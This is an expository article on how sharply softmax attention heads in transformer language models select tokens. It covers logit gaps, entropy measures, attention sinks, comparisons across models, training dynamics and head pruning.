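# Softmax attention as a soft argmax: how sharply trained attention heads select

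## What does a softmax attention head compute?

A transformer is a neural network for sequences, and almost every large language model is one. It works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation, where one stack of layers (the encoder) processes the source sentence and a second (the decoder) generates the translation. Most language models since then, including GPT-3, keep only the decoder, which predicts the next token from the tokens before it.

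Most of a transformer's computation handles each token separately, and attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head scores the current token and all earlier ones, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that sum to 1, and returns the weighted average of those tokens' value vectors. If one score is much higher than the rest, its weight is close to 1 and the result is nearly a copy of that token's value vector, as in a table lookup. If the scores are similar, the weights are too, and the result is close to an unweighted average.

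### From tokens to attention weights

A model begins by replacing each token with a vector, a list of numbers that training has set. Each layer then adds further vectors to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the update at one position as a plain addition:

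stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that acts on each position separately. Layers only add to the residual stream, so what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128.

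Each head has three matrices of its own, which it applies to the residual stream to produce three short vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. The names come from databases, where a query goes out, matches some key and brings back the value stored under it. For one query position with query q, the head scores the token at position j by the dot product of q with that token's key kⱼ (multiply matching components, add the products) and divides by the square root of the head dimension d:

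sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

This score is the logit. The dot product is divided by √d because its typical size grows with d. If the components of q and kⱼ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, as Vaswani and colleagues assume for illustration, the dot product has variance d, so its typical size is √d, or 8 for the 64-dimensional heads of their model. They suspected that such large values would make the softmax's gradients almost vanish and stall training. Two tokens whose dot products differ by 8 would get weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. After the division the difference is 1, and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The independence assumption fits a network at the start of training far better than a trained one, so the division gives the logits a reasonable initial size but doesn't determine how sharply the trained head selects.

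A decoder has to predict later tokens, so it must not attend to them. Causal masking prevents this by setting the logit of every later position to minus infinity, which gives those positions a weight of exactly 0. The nth token of a text can attend to n tokens, itself included, so the first token attends only to itself, with weight 1.

The softmax then turns the remaining logits into attention weights:

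wⱼ = exp(sⱼ / T) / Σₘ exp(sₘ / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens that the mask leaves open. T is the temperature, which standard attention holds at 1, and 1/T is the inverse temperature. All the weights from one query position together form an attention row. The head's result is the average of the value vectors under these weights:

output = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ

A last matrix maps this short vector back to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream. A layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the original transformer. Vaswani and colleagues described the layer as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and summing the products, so one can study a head by itself.

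Some papers leave the division by √d out of their formulas, including Elhage and colleagues and Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. This doesn't change what a head can compute, because the query matrix can absorb any constant factor. But it matters when comparing logits across papers, since a difference of 8 before the division becomes 8/√d after it.

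### Why "soft argmax" is the better name

For the scores 2, 5 and 3, the maximum is 5 and the argmax is its position, the second, which can be written as the list (0, 1, 0). The softmax of these scores is (0.042, 0.844, 0.114), a smoothed version of that list rather than of the maximum. The log-sum-exp function, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, is a smoothed version of the maximum and equals 5.17 for these scores. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) therefore treats "softmax" as a misnomer for "softargmax" and notes that the softargmax is the gradient of log-sum-exp. Veličković and colleagues acknowledge the misnomer in a footnote but keep "softmax" because the software libraries use it.

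Smoothing matters for training because gradient descent, which improves a network by many small adjustments, needs a slope to follow. An exact argmax provides none, because its output stays constant until a change in the scores reverses the order of the top two, and then it jumps. The softmax has a slope everywhere, but it gives every unmasked token a weight strictly between 0 and 1 (as long as there are at least two of them), however low the token's score.

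The term "argmax" could also mislead. In a program, an argmax returns an index, which the program can use to fetch the item stored there. A head outputs a blend of value vectors instead of an index, and later layers cannot in general tell from the blend which tokens went into it. For example, if three tokens have the single numbers 0, 1 and 2 as their values, the head outputs 1 whether it puts full weight on the middle token or half the weight on each of the outer two. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that averaging over positions reduces the "effective resolution" of attention, and proposed using several heads per layer as the remedy.

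### The two limits, and what lies between

Temperature controls how close the softmax is to the argmax. With scores of 2, 5 and 3, the second token has a weight of 0.844 at temperature 1. Its weight rises to 0.980 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.391 at temperature 10, not far above the one third it would have if all three weights were equal.

Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, prove both limits, and two scores are enough to see how. Dividing numerator and denominator by the first exponential gives the first token's weight as

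w₁ = 1 / (1 + exp((s₂ − s₁) / T))

As T falls towards zero, the first token's weight depends on which score is larger. If s₁ is larger, the exponent goes to minus infinity and the weight goes to 1; if s₁ is smaller, the weight goes to 0. If the scores tie, the exponent is 0 and each token has a weight of exactly one half at every temperature. As T grows without bound, the exponent goes to 0 whatever the scores are, so both weights approach one half. With n tokens, the weights approach 1/n and the head's output approaches the mean of the value vectors.

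Ties need some care, because theorists use two different idealisations of a perfectly sharp head. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, define both. Hard attention puts all the weight on one token, the earliest if several share the top score. Saturated attention divides the weight equally among the tokens that share the top score. The zero-temperature limit of the softmax is saturated attention, which coincides with hard attention whenever the top score is unique. (The theorem of Cotterell and colleagues awards a tie to the lowest index, but their own proof yields one half each, and the proof has it right.)

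The difference between saturated and hard attention affects what a network can compute. Even at the zero-temperature limit, a saturated head can average over many tokens. If it gives all tokens the same score, it takes their exact average, which is a way of counting. Merrill and colleagues show that transformers with saturated attention can recognise strings in which one symbol makes up the majority, which transformers restricted to hard attention cannot do.

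Trained heads have finite logits and a temperature above zero, so they fall between the limits. A head performs a near-hard lookup when its output is close to the value vector of a single token, and a graded average when its output depends on many tokens in proportion to their weights. In a related distinction, Veličković and colleagues call a function sharp if its output can be expressed using a fixed number of inputs, however many inputs there are. The maximum of a list is sharp in this sense, but the mean is not, because every item contributes to it.

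### How big a lead does one token need?

Adding the same constant to every logit in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized. Logits of 12, 15 and 13 therefore give the same weights as 2, 5 and 3. The weights depend only on the differences between logits. The ratio of two tokens' weights is exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the difference between their logits and T is the temperature. At temperature 1, a token whose logit is higher by 1 gets 2.7 times the weight, and one whose logit is higher by 5 gets 148 times. Doubling every logit doubles the differences, which has the same effect as halving the temperature.

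Studies of sharpness often use two differences between logits in the same row. The logit gap is the highest logit minus some other token's logit, and the logit spread is the highest logit minus the lowest.

How much weight a given gap buys depends on the number of tokens. Suppose that one token leads and the other n − 1 all trail it by the same gap g, at temperature 1. Since only differences count, set the trailing logits to 0 and the leading one to g. The leader then contributes e^g to the denominator and each of the others contributes 1, so the leader's weight is

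w = e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

Solving for the gap that yields a weight w gives

g = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

The first term depends only on the number of tokens, and the second only on the target weight. For a weight of 90%, the second term is ln 9, or about 2.2. With 10 tokens, the first term is also about 2.2, so the leader's score gap must be about 4.4.

| Tokens in the row | Gap for 50% of the weight | Gap for 90% | Gap for 99% |
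|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 16.1 |

Every tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the required logit gap, which multiplies the ratio between the leader's weight and each other token's weight by ten. With 100,000 tokens, a leader with 90% of the weight must have about 900,000 times the weight of each other token. If the gap stays fixed at 5, the leader gets 94% of the weight among 10 tokens, 13% among 1,000 and 0.15% among 100,000. Veličković and colleagues call this flattening dispersion, and prove that it must eventually occur as length grows if the logits stay within fixed bounds.

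Scores in real attention rows are less uniform than in this model. Usually a few tokens score close to the top token and the rest score far below it. Even thousands of tokens that score 15 below the top token get very little weight combined. If g is the gap between the two highest scores, the formula gives the lowest weight the top token can have, and its true weight is higher whenever other tokens are more than g below it.

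### Counting the tokens that share the weight

The largest weight in a row leaves open how the remainder falls. A measure that takes in the whole row is the attention entropy, the Shannon entropy of the weights:

H = −Σⱼ wⱼ ln wⱼ

The entropy H of a row of attention weights is 0 when one token has all the weight and ln n when n tokens share it equally. Its exponential, e^H, is easier to interpret because it is the effective number of tokens, which is 1 for a perfect lookup, n for a plain mean over n tokens, and in between for every other row. For the scores 2, 5 and 3, the effective number is 1.7 at temperature 1, falls to 1.1 at temperature 0.5, and comes close to 3 at temperature 10. A fall in entropy towards zero, whether during training or because the inverse temperature rises, is called entropy collapse.

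The softmax weights are the ones that maximise the average logit plus T times the entropy, where T is the temperature. Cotterell and colleagues prove this, and *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) presents the same result as an argmax with an entropy term added. At low temperature the average logit dominates the sum, so the weights concentrate on the highest-scoring token, and they become more even as the temperature rises and the entropy term takes over.

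The effective number can rise while the largest weight stays the same, because many tiny weights together raise the count. If one token has 90% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective number is 1.7 in a row of 10 tokens, 2.8 in a row of 1,000 and 4.4 in a row of 100,000.

The opposite error, mistaking diffuse attention for sharp selection, is more serious in practice. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives large attention weight whatever its content. Its share of the row's weight is the sink mass, and the weights on all other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1, form the content distribution. Suppose a row of 1,000 tokens has a sink mass of 90% and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other tokens. Its effective number, the exponential of its entropy, is 2.8, which looks like sharp selection, but the content distribution is flat, with an effective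 number of 999. The entropy of a whole row may therefore reflect little more than the size of the sink.

### Scoring and moving are separate

A softmax attention head computes weights from queries and keys, then applies them to the values. These two steps use different matrices, and Elhage and colleagues based their analysis on this separation. They multiply the query and key matrices into one matrix, the QK circuit, which determines the tokens that a head draws on. They also combine the value and output matrices into the OV circuit, which determines what a token contributes to the residual stream at a given attention weight. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes a head's output as a sum over earlier positions, where each term is the attention weight times the residual stream at that position times the OV matrix. The division remains standard,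 and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, explains attention in the same terms.

If we set aside the normalisation of the residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues do, all the non-linearity in a one-layer model with attention but no MLPs lies in how it computes its attention weights. If we record those weights in one run and then run the model again with the weights frozen at the recorded values, the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

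A token's contribution to a head's output is its weight times its value vector, so a token with 90% of the weight and a value vector near zero contributes almost nothing. What a head moves from a token does not depend on which position attends to it. This causes characteristic errors in the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied. A head that uses an earlier "keep" to make "in mind" and "at bay" more likely must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely, because the QK circuit matches "keep" with the current word, the OV circuit determines how "keep" affects the next word, and neither depends on all three words at once.

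## How sharp are attention heads in trained models?

In the open models that researchers have measured, most heads outside the first layer put nearly all of their weight on a small fraction of the tokens, though that fraction can still contain hundreds of tokens. A large part of the weight also tends to fall on the attention sink, so a row of attention weights can look much sharper than the head's selection among the other tokens. How sharp a head appears therefore depends on the measure and on whether the sink is included.

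### Three measures and what each misses

Studies of trained models mostly use the largest weight in a row, the attention entropy (or its exponential, the effective number of tokens), or the top-k share, which is the weight that the k highest-weighted tokens hold together. Each of these turns thousands of weights into one number, and rows with very different shapes can agree on that number. Here are four made-up rows of 1,000 tokens:

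| How the weight falls | Largest weight | Effective number | Top-10 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens with 50% each | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 |
| One token with 50%, the rest even | 0.50 | 63 | 0.50 |
| 63 tokens with equal weights | 0.016 | 63 | 0.16 |
| Ten tokens with 10% each | 0.10 | 10 | 1.00 |

The largest weight in a row can be 0.50 when two tokens share the weight equally, or when one token has half and the rest is spread thinly over 999 others. The effective number can be 63 whether or not one token has much more weight than the others. The top-10 share is 1.00 whether two tokens share all the weight or ten do.

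Sequence length complicates all three. A largest weight of 0.05 is five times the even share among 100 tokens, but 5,000 times the even share among 100,000. *Curse of High Dimensionality Issue in Transformer for Long-context Modeling* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) accounts for length by defining a row of L attention weights as ρ-sparse if at least one weight exceeds 1/(Lρ). With ρ = 0.01, some token must have more than 100 times the even share. Zhang, You and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that a row is ρ-sparse and argue that this probability rises with length.

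That is compatible with dispersion, even though it sounds like the opposite. In the earlier example, the leading token has a logit gap of 5 in a row of 100,000 tokens and gets only 0.15% of the weight. The threshold at that length is 0.1%, so the row still counts as sparse.

The usual way to correct entropy for row length is to divide it by ln n, its maximum for a row of n tokens. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this, which gives a value between 0 and 1 at any length. The same normalised value still means more tokens in a longer row, because the effective number of tokens is n raised to the power of the normalised entropy. A value of 0.5 corresponds to 32 tokens out of 1,000 and to 316 out of 100,000.

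A more serious error comes from averaging attention rows before computing their entropy. Researchers average over many query positions and texts to describe a whole head. Because entropy is concave, the entropy of the average row is at least as high as the average of the rows' entropies, and usually higher. For example, suppose a head always puts all its weight on the token just before the current one. Every row has an entropy of 0, but averaging the rows over 1,000 positions gives an even spread over 1,000 tokens, and so an effective number of 1,000. The excess reflects how much the head's target moves between queries, not how sharply the head selects each time. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by computing the entropy for each sample and then averaging.

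Geometric averaging distorts in another way, by shifting weight from tokens that are heavy only in some rows to tokens that are heavy in every row. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, represent each head by the geometric mean of its rows, rescaled to sum to 1. For the rows (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.01, 0.49), this gives (0.78, 0.11, 0.11). In Pythia-70M, the smallest model they tested from a family of open research models, the averaging raises the sink's share from 0.08 to 0.43.

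A sharp head is not necessarily an important one. Gupta and colleagues studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers. In its first layer, two heads had the same low normalised entropy of 0.22 on a task that combined a multiplication and an addition. Removing one of them had roughly five times the effect of removing any other head at any layer, while removing the second had almost no effect. TabPFN attends across columns of a table instead of words, so the result is weak evidence about how common such heads are in language models.

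### How many tokens hold most of the weight?

Most top-k measurements come from work on sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed for long inputs by computing attention over a subset of the tokens. In *Kascade*, Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In almost all heads, the top 256 tokens held 95% of the attention weight. The exception was layer 0, the first layer, where the weights were considerably flatter. The inputs averaged about 2,300 tokens, so 256 tokens would have held about 11% of the weight if it had been spread evenly.

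*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) counts how many tokens, starting from the one with the highest weight, are needed to reach 75% of a head's attention. It tested Llama-3-8B on 50 samples of 4,000 tokens, each made of Wikipedia excerpts, and used the last token's attention row in each sample. The paper shows the results as histograms over the 32 heads in the first layer and in layer 16, without exact counts. A small number of the 4,000 tokens was enough, especially in layer 16. But 75% is easy to reach when there is a strong sink, because a sink with that much weight reaches it alone.

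Mazaré, Szilvasy and colleagues (2025) removed this problem in *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing*, using much longer inputs. They gave Llama-3.1-8B inputs of 100,000 tokens and set aside the first token and the most recent 2,047, because queries score both higher than the rest. Averaged over ten prompts, the top 256 remaining tokens, about a quarter of one percent of the input, still received most of the remaining weight in most heads, with layer 0 again the exception. The concentration therefore cannot come only from the sink and the nearest neighbours. However, "most of the weight" is a weaker result than 95%. It also describes only how a head divides the weight left over from the sink and the recent tokens, and that weight can be very small.

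Should one call a row sharp if 256 of its 2,300 tokens hold 95% of the weight? It is certainly sparse, since the other nine tenths of the tokens share 5%. But it may be far from one-hot, the case in which a single token has all the weight. The 95% figure is compatible with one token holding nearly everything, and just as compatible with 256 tokens holding 0.37% each. In the even case the effective number is about 350, if the remaining 5% is spread evenly too, and the head's output is an average over hundreds of value vectors, none of which contributes even one percent. (How many tokens a model needs to keep its accuracy is a separate matter, which depends on the values and the later layers as well as the weights.)

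The sink makes the top-k share even harder to interpret. Suppose the first token has 80% of the weight in one of these rows. The other 255 tokens in the top 256 then need only 15 of the remaining 20 percentage points, or three quarters of the content distribution, to bring the total to 95%. If the sink held 94.4% of the weight, the top 256 would reach 95% even if the content distribution were flat.

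The same caution applies to the largest weight, which can never be lower than the sink's weight. In a head with a sink mass of 80%, the largest weight is at least 0.8 however the head distributes its remaining attention. To tell whether such a head selects a particular word, one needs the largest weight in the content distribution.

All three top-k studies used 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3 series, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across model families would be. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on closed models, because the developers keep the parameters private and the interfaces return text but not attention weights.

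### How heads and layers differ

The most consistent finding is that attention in the first layer is flat. The sparse methods of Deshmukh and colleagues and of Mazaré and colleagues both still compute full attention in layer 0. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *ProxyAttn*, also found a very dense first layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a task that hides one item in about 8,000 tokens of filler text.

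Wang and colleagues conclude that within the other layers, heads differ more in how widely they spread their weight than in which tokens they rank highest. They took the 1,024 tokens that one head weighted most and added up the weight another head gave them. Outside the first layer, the totals were very high. They also ranked the tokens by average weight across all heads and looked at each head's weights in that order. Every head gave high weight to the leading tokens, but some gave almost none to the rest, while others still gave noticeable weight much further down the list.

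Deshmukh and colleagues found a similar overlap between layers. They averaged the attention rows of all heads in a layer and picked the top 256 tokens. For most pairs of nearby layers, the tokens picked in the earlier layer held more than 98% of the weight that the later layer gave to its own top 256. Part of this agreement is trivial, because if nearly every head gives the first token a large weight, that token is in every top set and is enough to produce a high score. Averaging also obscures differences between heads. When they reused one layer's selection in a later layer, matching each head to its most similar counterpart preserved accuracy better than matching heads by their arbitrary numbers.

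In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, Chen and colleagues identified the heads whose entropy in the last token's attention row was consistently low (sharp) or consistently high (flat) across 11 tasks. Most of the low-entropy heads attended to a sink or to nearby tokens. The high-entropy heads spread their weight unevenly across the whole text, picking out scattered tokens relevant to the task. Switching off the high-entropy heads also damaged performance most.

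So in this model, ranking heads by entropy would have put those that mostly attend to a sink or to their neighbours at the sharp end, and those that select relevant words from a long text at the flat end. The entropy was correct for each row as a whole, but it doesn't measure how sharply a head selects among the words.

### Separating the sink from the rest

There is an exact way to split a row's entropy into a part that depends only on the sink and a part that involves the other tokens. Let s be the sink mass and let πᵢ be the content distribution, so that the other tokens have weights (1 − s)πᵢ. The entropy of the whole row is then

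H = −s ln s − Σᵢ (1 − s)πᵢ ln[(1 − s)πᵢ]

The logarithm of the product is ln(1 − s) + ln πᵢ. Since the πᵢ sum to 1, the sum splits into two simple terms:

H = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) − (1 − s) Σᵢ πᵢ ln πᵢ

The first two terms are the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities s and 1 − s, the binary entropy H_b(s). The last sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the content distribution. Hence

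H = H_b(s) + (1 − s) H(content)

Papamichalis and Ruane use this identity, a case of the chain rule for entropy, throughout their study. One of their example rows has a sink and two other tokens, with weights (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). The sink mass is 0.90 and the content distribution is (0.80, 0.20). The binary entropy of 0.90 is 0.325 and the content entropy is 0.500, so

H = 0.325 + 0.10 × 0.500 = 0.375

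The split between the two content tokens contributes only 0.050 of the total entropy. If the head divided the remaining tenth evenly between them, H would rise to 0.394, and if it gave the whole tenth to one of them, H would fall to 0.325, so H varies by at most 0.07 however the tenth is divided. Changing the sink's weight has a far greater effect. The row (0.70, 0.24, 0.06) divides its content in the same four-to-one ratio, but its entropy is 0.761, twice as high.

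Entropy can even rank two heads in the wrong order for how sharply they select among content tokens. In another example from Papamichalis and Ruane, the row (0.95, 0.025, 0.025) has an entropy of 0.233, and the row (0.5, 0.4995, 0.0005) has an entropy of 0.697, where the first entry in each row is the sink. The first row is much sharper by this measure, but it splits its content weight evenly between two tokens, while the second gives 99.9% of its content weight to one token.

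The simplest remedy is to report two numbers, the sink mass and the content entropy. Papamichalis and Ruane tracked whole-row entropy and content entropy across the layers of ten trained models and found that the two moved in opposite directions in 9% to 47% of layer-to-layer steps, depending on the model. This weakens any conclusion drawn from a plot of whole-row entropy by layer. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* includes such a plot for inputs of 1,000 tokens, which shows low entropy in all layers and a marked drop after the first. That drop could come from heads selecting more narrowly or from a sink that forms after the first layer.

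### When do two heads attend alike?

Researchers also compare attention rows, for example to sort heads into types or find duplicates. Common measures are cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions lie from their average. Researchers first have to decide whether to keep the sink or remove it and rescale the other weights. Papamichalis and Ruane found that papers rarely report this choice, and they set out to measure how much it affects the results.

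Including or excluding the sink can change which attention rows look most similar. Take p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and q = (0.70, 0.24, 0.06) from the entropy calculation above, and let r = (0.90, 0.02, 0.08), which is p with its two non-sink weights swapped. With the sink included, p is closer to r than to q, with cosine similarities of 0.996 and 0.969. Without the sink, p and q are both (0.80, 0.20), while r is (0.20, 0.80) and its similarity to p falls to 0.47. Euclidean distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence also put p closer to r with the sink and closer to q without it. A strong sink also keeps similarity high whatever else the heads attend to. If two heads each give the sink at least 80% of their weight, their cosine similarity must be above 0.94, even if the rest of their weight falls on different words.

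To see how often this happens in trained models, Papamichalis and Ruane tested ten: GPT-2, five sizes of Pythia, Qwen2.5-1.5B, two Llama 3.2 models and the image classifier ViT-B/16. For the language models, they used 2,000 sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They drew 50,000 sets of three heads from each model and checked which of two heads was more similar to the third, with and without the sink.

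| Model | Mean sink mass | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.04 | 17–23% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.08 | 31–34% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.28 | 43–44% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.52 | 42–44% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.59 | 40–41% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.64 | 40–42% |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.68 | 35–38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 43–44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 | 44–47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.86 | 44–47% |

The ranges cover the three similarity measures. Two unrelated procedures would disagree half the time, so in the Llama models the verdict with the attention sink is almost no help in predicting the verdict without it.

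The sink masses overstate the first token's share of a full row, so they need correcting before comparison with other studies. Papamichalis and Ruane kept only the first 64 tokens of each language-model row, to give all rows the same length, and rescaled their weights to sum to 1. In Llama-3.2-1B, windows of 32 to 128 tokens contained between 60% and 71% of the original weight, so the first token's share of a full row cannot average more than 71%, against 84% within the window. The cut affects the reversals less. In three models for which Papamichalis and Ruane varied the window, the reversal rate for the Jensen-Shannon divergence changed by at most about two percentage points. Using one geometric-mean row per head also made little difference, since ordinary averages gave reversal rates of 18% to 45%.

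Papamichalis and Ruane propose the Aitchison distance, which compares the logarithms of the ratios between weights. Its square splits exactly into a sink term and a content term, and the content term is the same whether or not the sink is removed first. Its reversal rate of zero follows from that definition, so it isn't empirical evidence for the distance. Taking logarithms gives importance to differences between tiny weights, which hardly affect a head's output, but they found that pairs involving a weight below one in a million accounted for at most 4.6% of the squared content distance. They also found that most of the benefit came from removing the sink. On rows without it, the Jensen-Shannon divergence ranked pairs of heads in almost the same order as the Aitchison distance, although the two measures gave different nearest neighbours for 13% to 27% of the heads.

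Including or excluding sinks can also change how heads are classified. In 2019 Clark and colleagues grouped the heads of BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their attention rows. Papamichalis and Ruane rebuilt this procedure on texts of 128 tokens. In BERT the main sink is the separator token at the end of the input, and 68 of the 144 heads gave it more than half of their attention weight. With the sinks included, the clustering recovered this group of heads almost intact. Without them, the group largely dissolved, and the two clusterings agreed little more than they would by chance. The original grouping did reflect a real feature of the attention rows, since the heads that attend to the separator exist. But it sorted heads by how much weight they give the sink, and a reader could easily mistake this for a grouping by what they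 do with the text.

### Does attention sharpen during training?

The entropy of attention rows tends to fall as a model learns. Chen and colleagues trained a 573-million-parameter model from scratch and found that entropy generally declined, but by very different amounts across heads. In the deep layers, the heads' entropies diverged quickly and then converged somewhat, while in the shallow layers they diverged slowly throughout training. They interpret this variation as a sign that heads are taking on different functions. Because they measured whole rows, some of the variation could instead come from attention sinks growing at different speeds in different heads.

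Papamichalis and Ruane used artificial rows to show that whole-row entropy can be a misleading measure of sharpness. When they raised the sink mass from 0.06 to 0.85 and left the spread of the content unchanged, the entropy fell by 70%, from 2.71 to 0.82. When they lowered the sink mass from 0.70 to 0.05 and also concentrated the content heavily, the entropy fell by only 27%. Entropy alone would therefore suggest much more sharpening in the first case, even though the content sharpened only in the second.

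They then examined training checkpoints of five Pythia models. For each model, they measured how far entropy fell from the first checkpoint to its lowest point, then subtracted the fall in content entropy. The remainder is the part of the fall that sharper selection among the content tokens does not account for.

| Model | Share of the entropy decline not due to content sharpening |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30% |
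| Pythia-160M | 53% |
| Pythia-410M | 70% |
| Pythia-1B | 95% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 79% |

In the 1B model, whole-row entropy fell by about 1.6, while content entropy changed by 0.07. Papamichalis and Ruane write that most of the measured decline comes from the sink growing. This is clearly true for the three larger models, barely true for the 160M model, and not true for the 70M model, where sharper content selection accounts for most of the decline.

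The identity shows how a growing sink lowers the entropy. The binary term rose slightly in all five models, so the fall came entirely from the product (1 − s)H(content), which can shrink through either factor. In the 1B model, the content entropy hardly changed, and the product fell mainly because less weight remained outside the sink. For a single row, the calculation if anything understates the sink's role, because it subtracts the full fall in content entropy, although that fall is multiplied by (1 − s) in the row's entropy.

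These shares come from an exploratory analysis that followed a failed prediction. Before running the experiment, Papamichalis and Ruane predicted that the content distribution would stay roughly constant while the sink emerged. They measured this by the Aitchison distance between the content distribution and a flat one, which changed by 57% in the 70M model, 72% in the 160M model, 85% in the 410M model, 16% in the 1B model and 42% in the 1.4B model. The prediction therefore approximately held only for the 1B model. Its failure rules out the simple account in which the sink grows and nothing else changes. It doesn't invalidate the entropy figures, because when very small weights shrink further, the Aitchison distance can change greatly while entropy hardly changes. Since all the models belong to one family and the rows again stop at 64 tokens, the shares may differ in other model families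 or longer rows.

### Should the sink count when removing heads?

Papamichalis and Ruane pruned heads from the models to test whether the sink can always be discarded when comparing heads. They treated a head as redundant if another head had very similar attention, removed the most redundant 20%, and measured perplexity, which indicates how poorly a model predicts text. The following results all use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so the two pruning criteria differ only in whether the comparison includes the sink. The last column gives two runs that removed heads at random.

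| Model | Unpruned | Sink included | Sink removed | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 2,094 | 70.5 | 187 and 296 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.1 | 311 | 25.3 | 39 and 309 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 112 | 28.1 | 30 and 35 |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 43.5 | 74.5 | 106 | 314 and 171 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20.4 | 33.4 | 593 | 54 and 47 |

In the Llama models and Qwen, including the sink in the comparison badly damaged the model, more than removing heads at random did. This is probably because two heads with large sinks look like duplicates even when they attend to different words, so the procedure removes necessary heads. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, excluding the sink did more damage than including it, so the sink mass must carry some information about what a head does in those models.

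Results with the Aitchison distance were also inconclusive. When Papamichalis and Ruane compared heads only within the same layer and kept one of each redundant pair, the distance's content term gave the best results of all their criteria on the Llama models and Qwen, with perplexities between 23 and 45. The same procedure raised GPT-2's perplexity to about 450, and results varied widely between repeated runs.

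The nine language models split according to how much the sink mass varied from head to head. The average sink mass cannot explain the split, since it is 0.68 in both GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had opposite results. In the Llama models almost all heads have a similar sink, so sink mass does little to distinguish them. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models it varies more, and may mark different kinds of heads. Papamichalis and Ruane turned this into a rule with fixed thresholds and tried it on three new models. It predicted the better criterion correctly for DistilGPT2, made no prediction for SmolLM2-135M, which lay on the boundary, and was wrong for OPT-125M. The heads in OPT-125M have uniformly large sinks, so the rule predicted that ignoring them would work better, but the best criterion was the within-layer comparison that included the sink, with a perplexity of 57 against 69 for the content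 distance. Papamichalis and Ruane therefore offer the rule as a description of the nine models they fitted it to, not as a way to decide in advance whether the sink should count.

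## What sets how sharp a head is?

The logits in a row depend on how long the query and key vectors are and on how closely they point the same way. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the logit of token j is

sⱼ = |q| |kⱼ| cos θⱼ / √d

where |q| and |kⱼ| are the lengths of the query and the key. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The query's length is the same for every token in the row, so a longer query widens all the logit gaps in proportion and leaves the order of the tokens as it was. The order depends on the keys' lengths and angles. Training can sharpen a head by turning its vectors or by lengthening them, but the cosine stops at 1, whereas the lengths have no such limit.

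### Why divide by the square root of the head dimension?

Attention divides the dot product by √d to keep its standard deviation at 1 for any head dimension d. The argument assumes, as in the first section, that the components of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Each product qᵢkᵢ then has mean 0, and its variance is the mean of qᵢ² times the mean of kᵢ², which is 1. Variances of independent terms add, so the sum of d such products has variance d and standard deviation √d.

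The same result follows from lengths and angles. Each vector's squared length averages d, so its length is about √d, and the product of the query and key lengths is about d. Their dot product is typically only about √d, so the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d, or 0.125 for a 64-dimensional head. They are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors in many dimensions usually are. After division by √d, a typical logit has size about 1, but it could reach about √d, here 8, if the query and key pointed the same way. An untrained head therefore starts with fairly even weights, and training can make it a good deal sharper by changing only the directions of its vectors.

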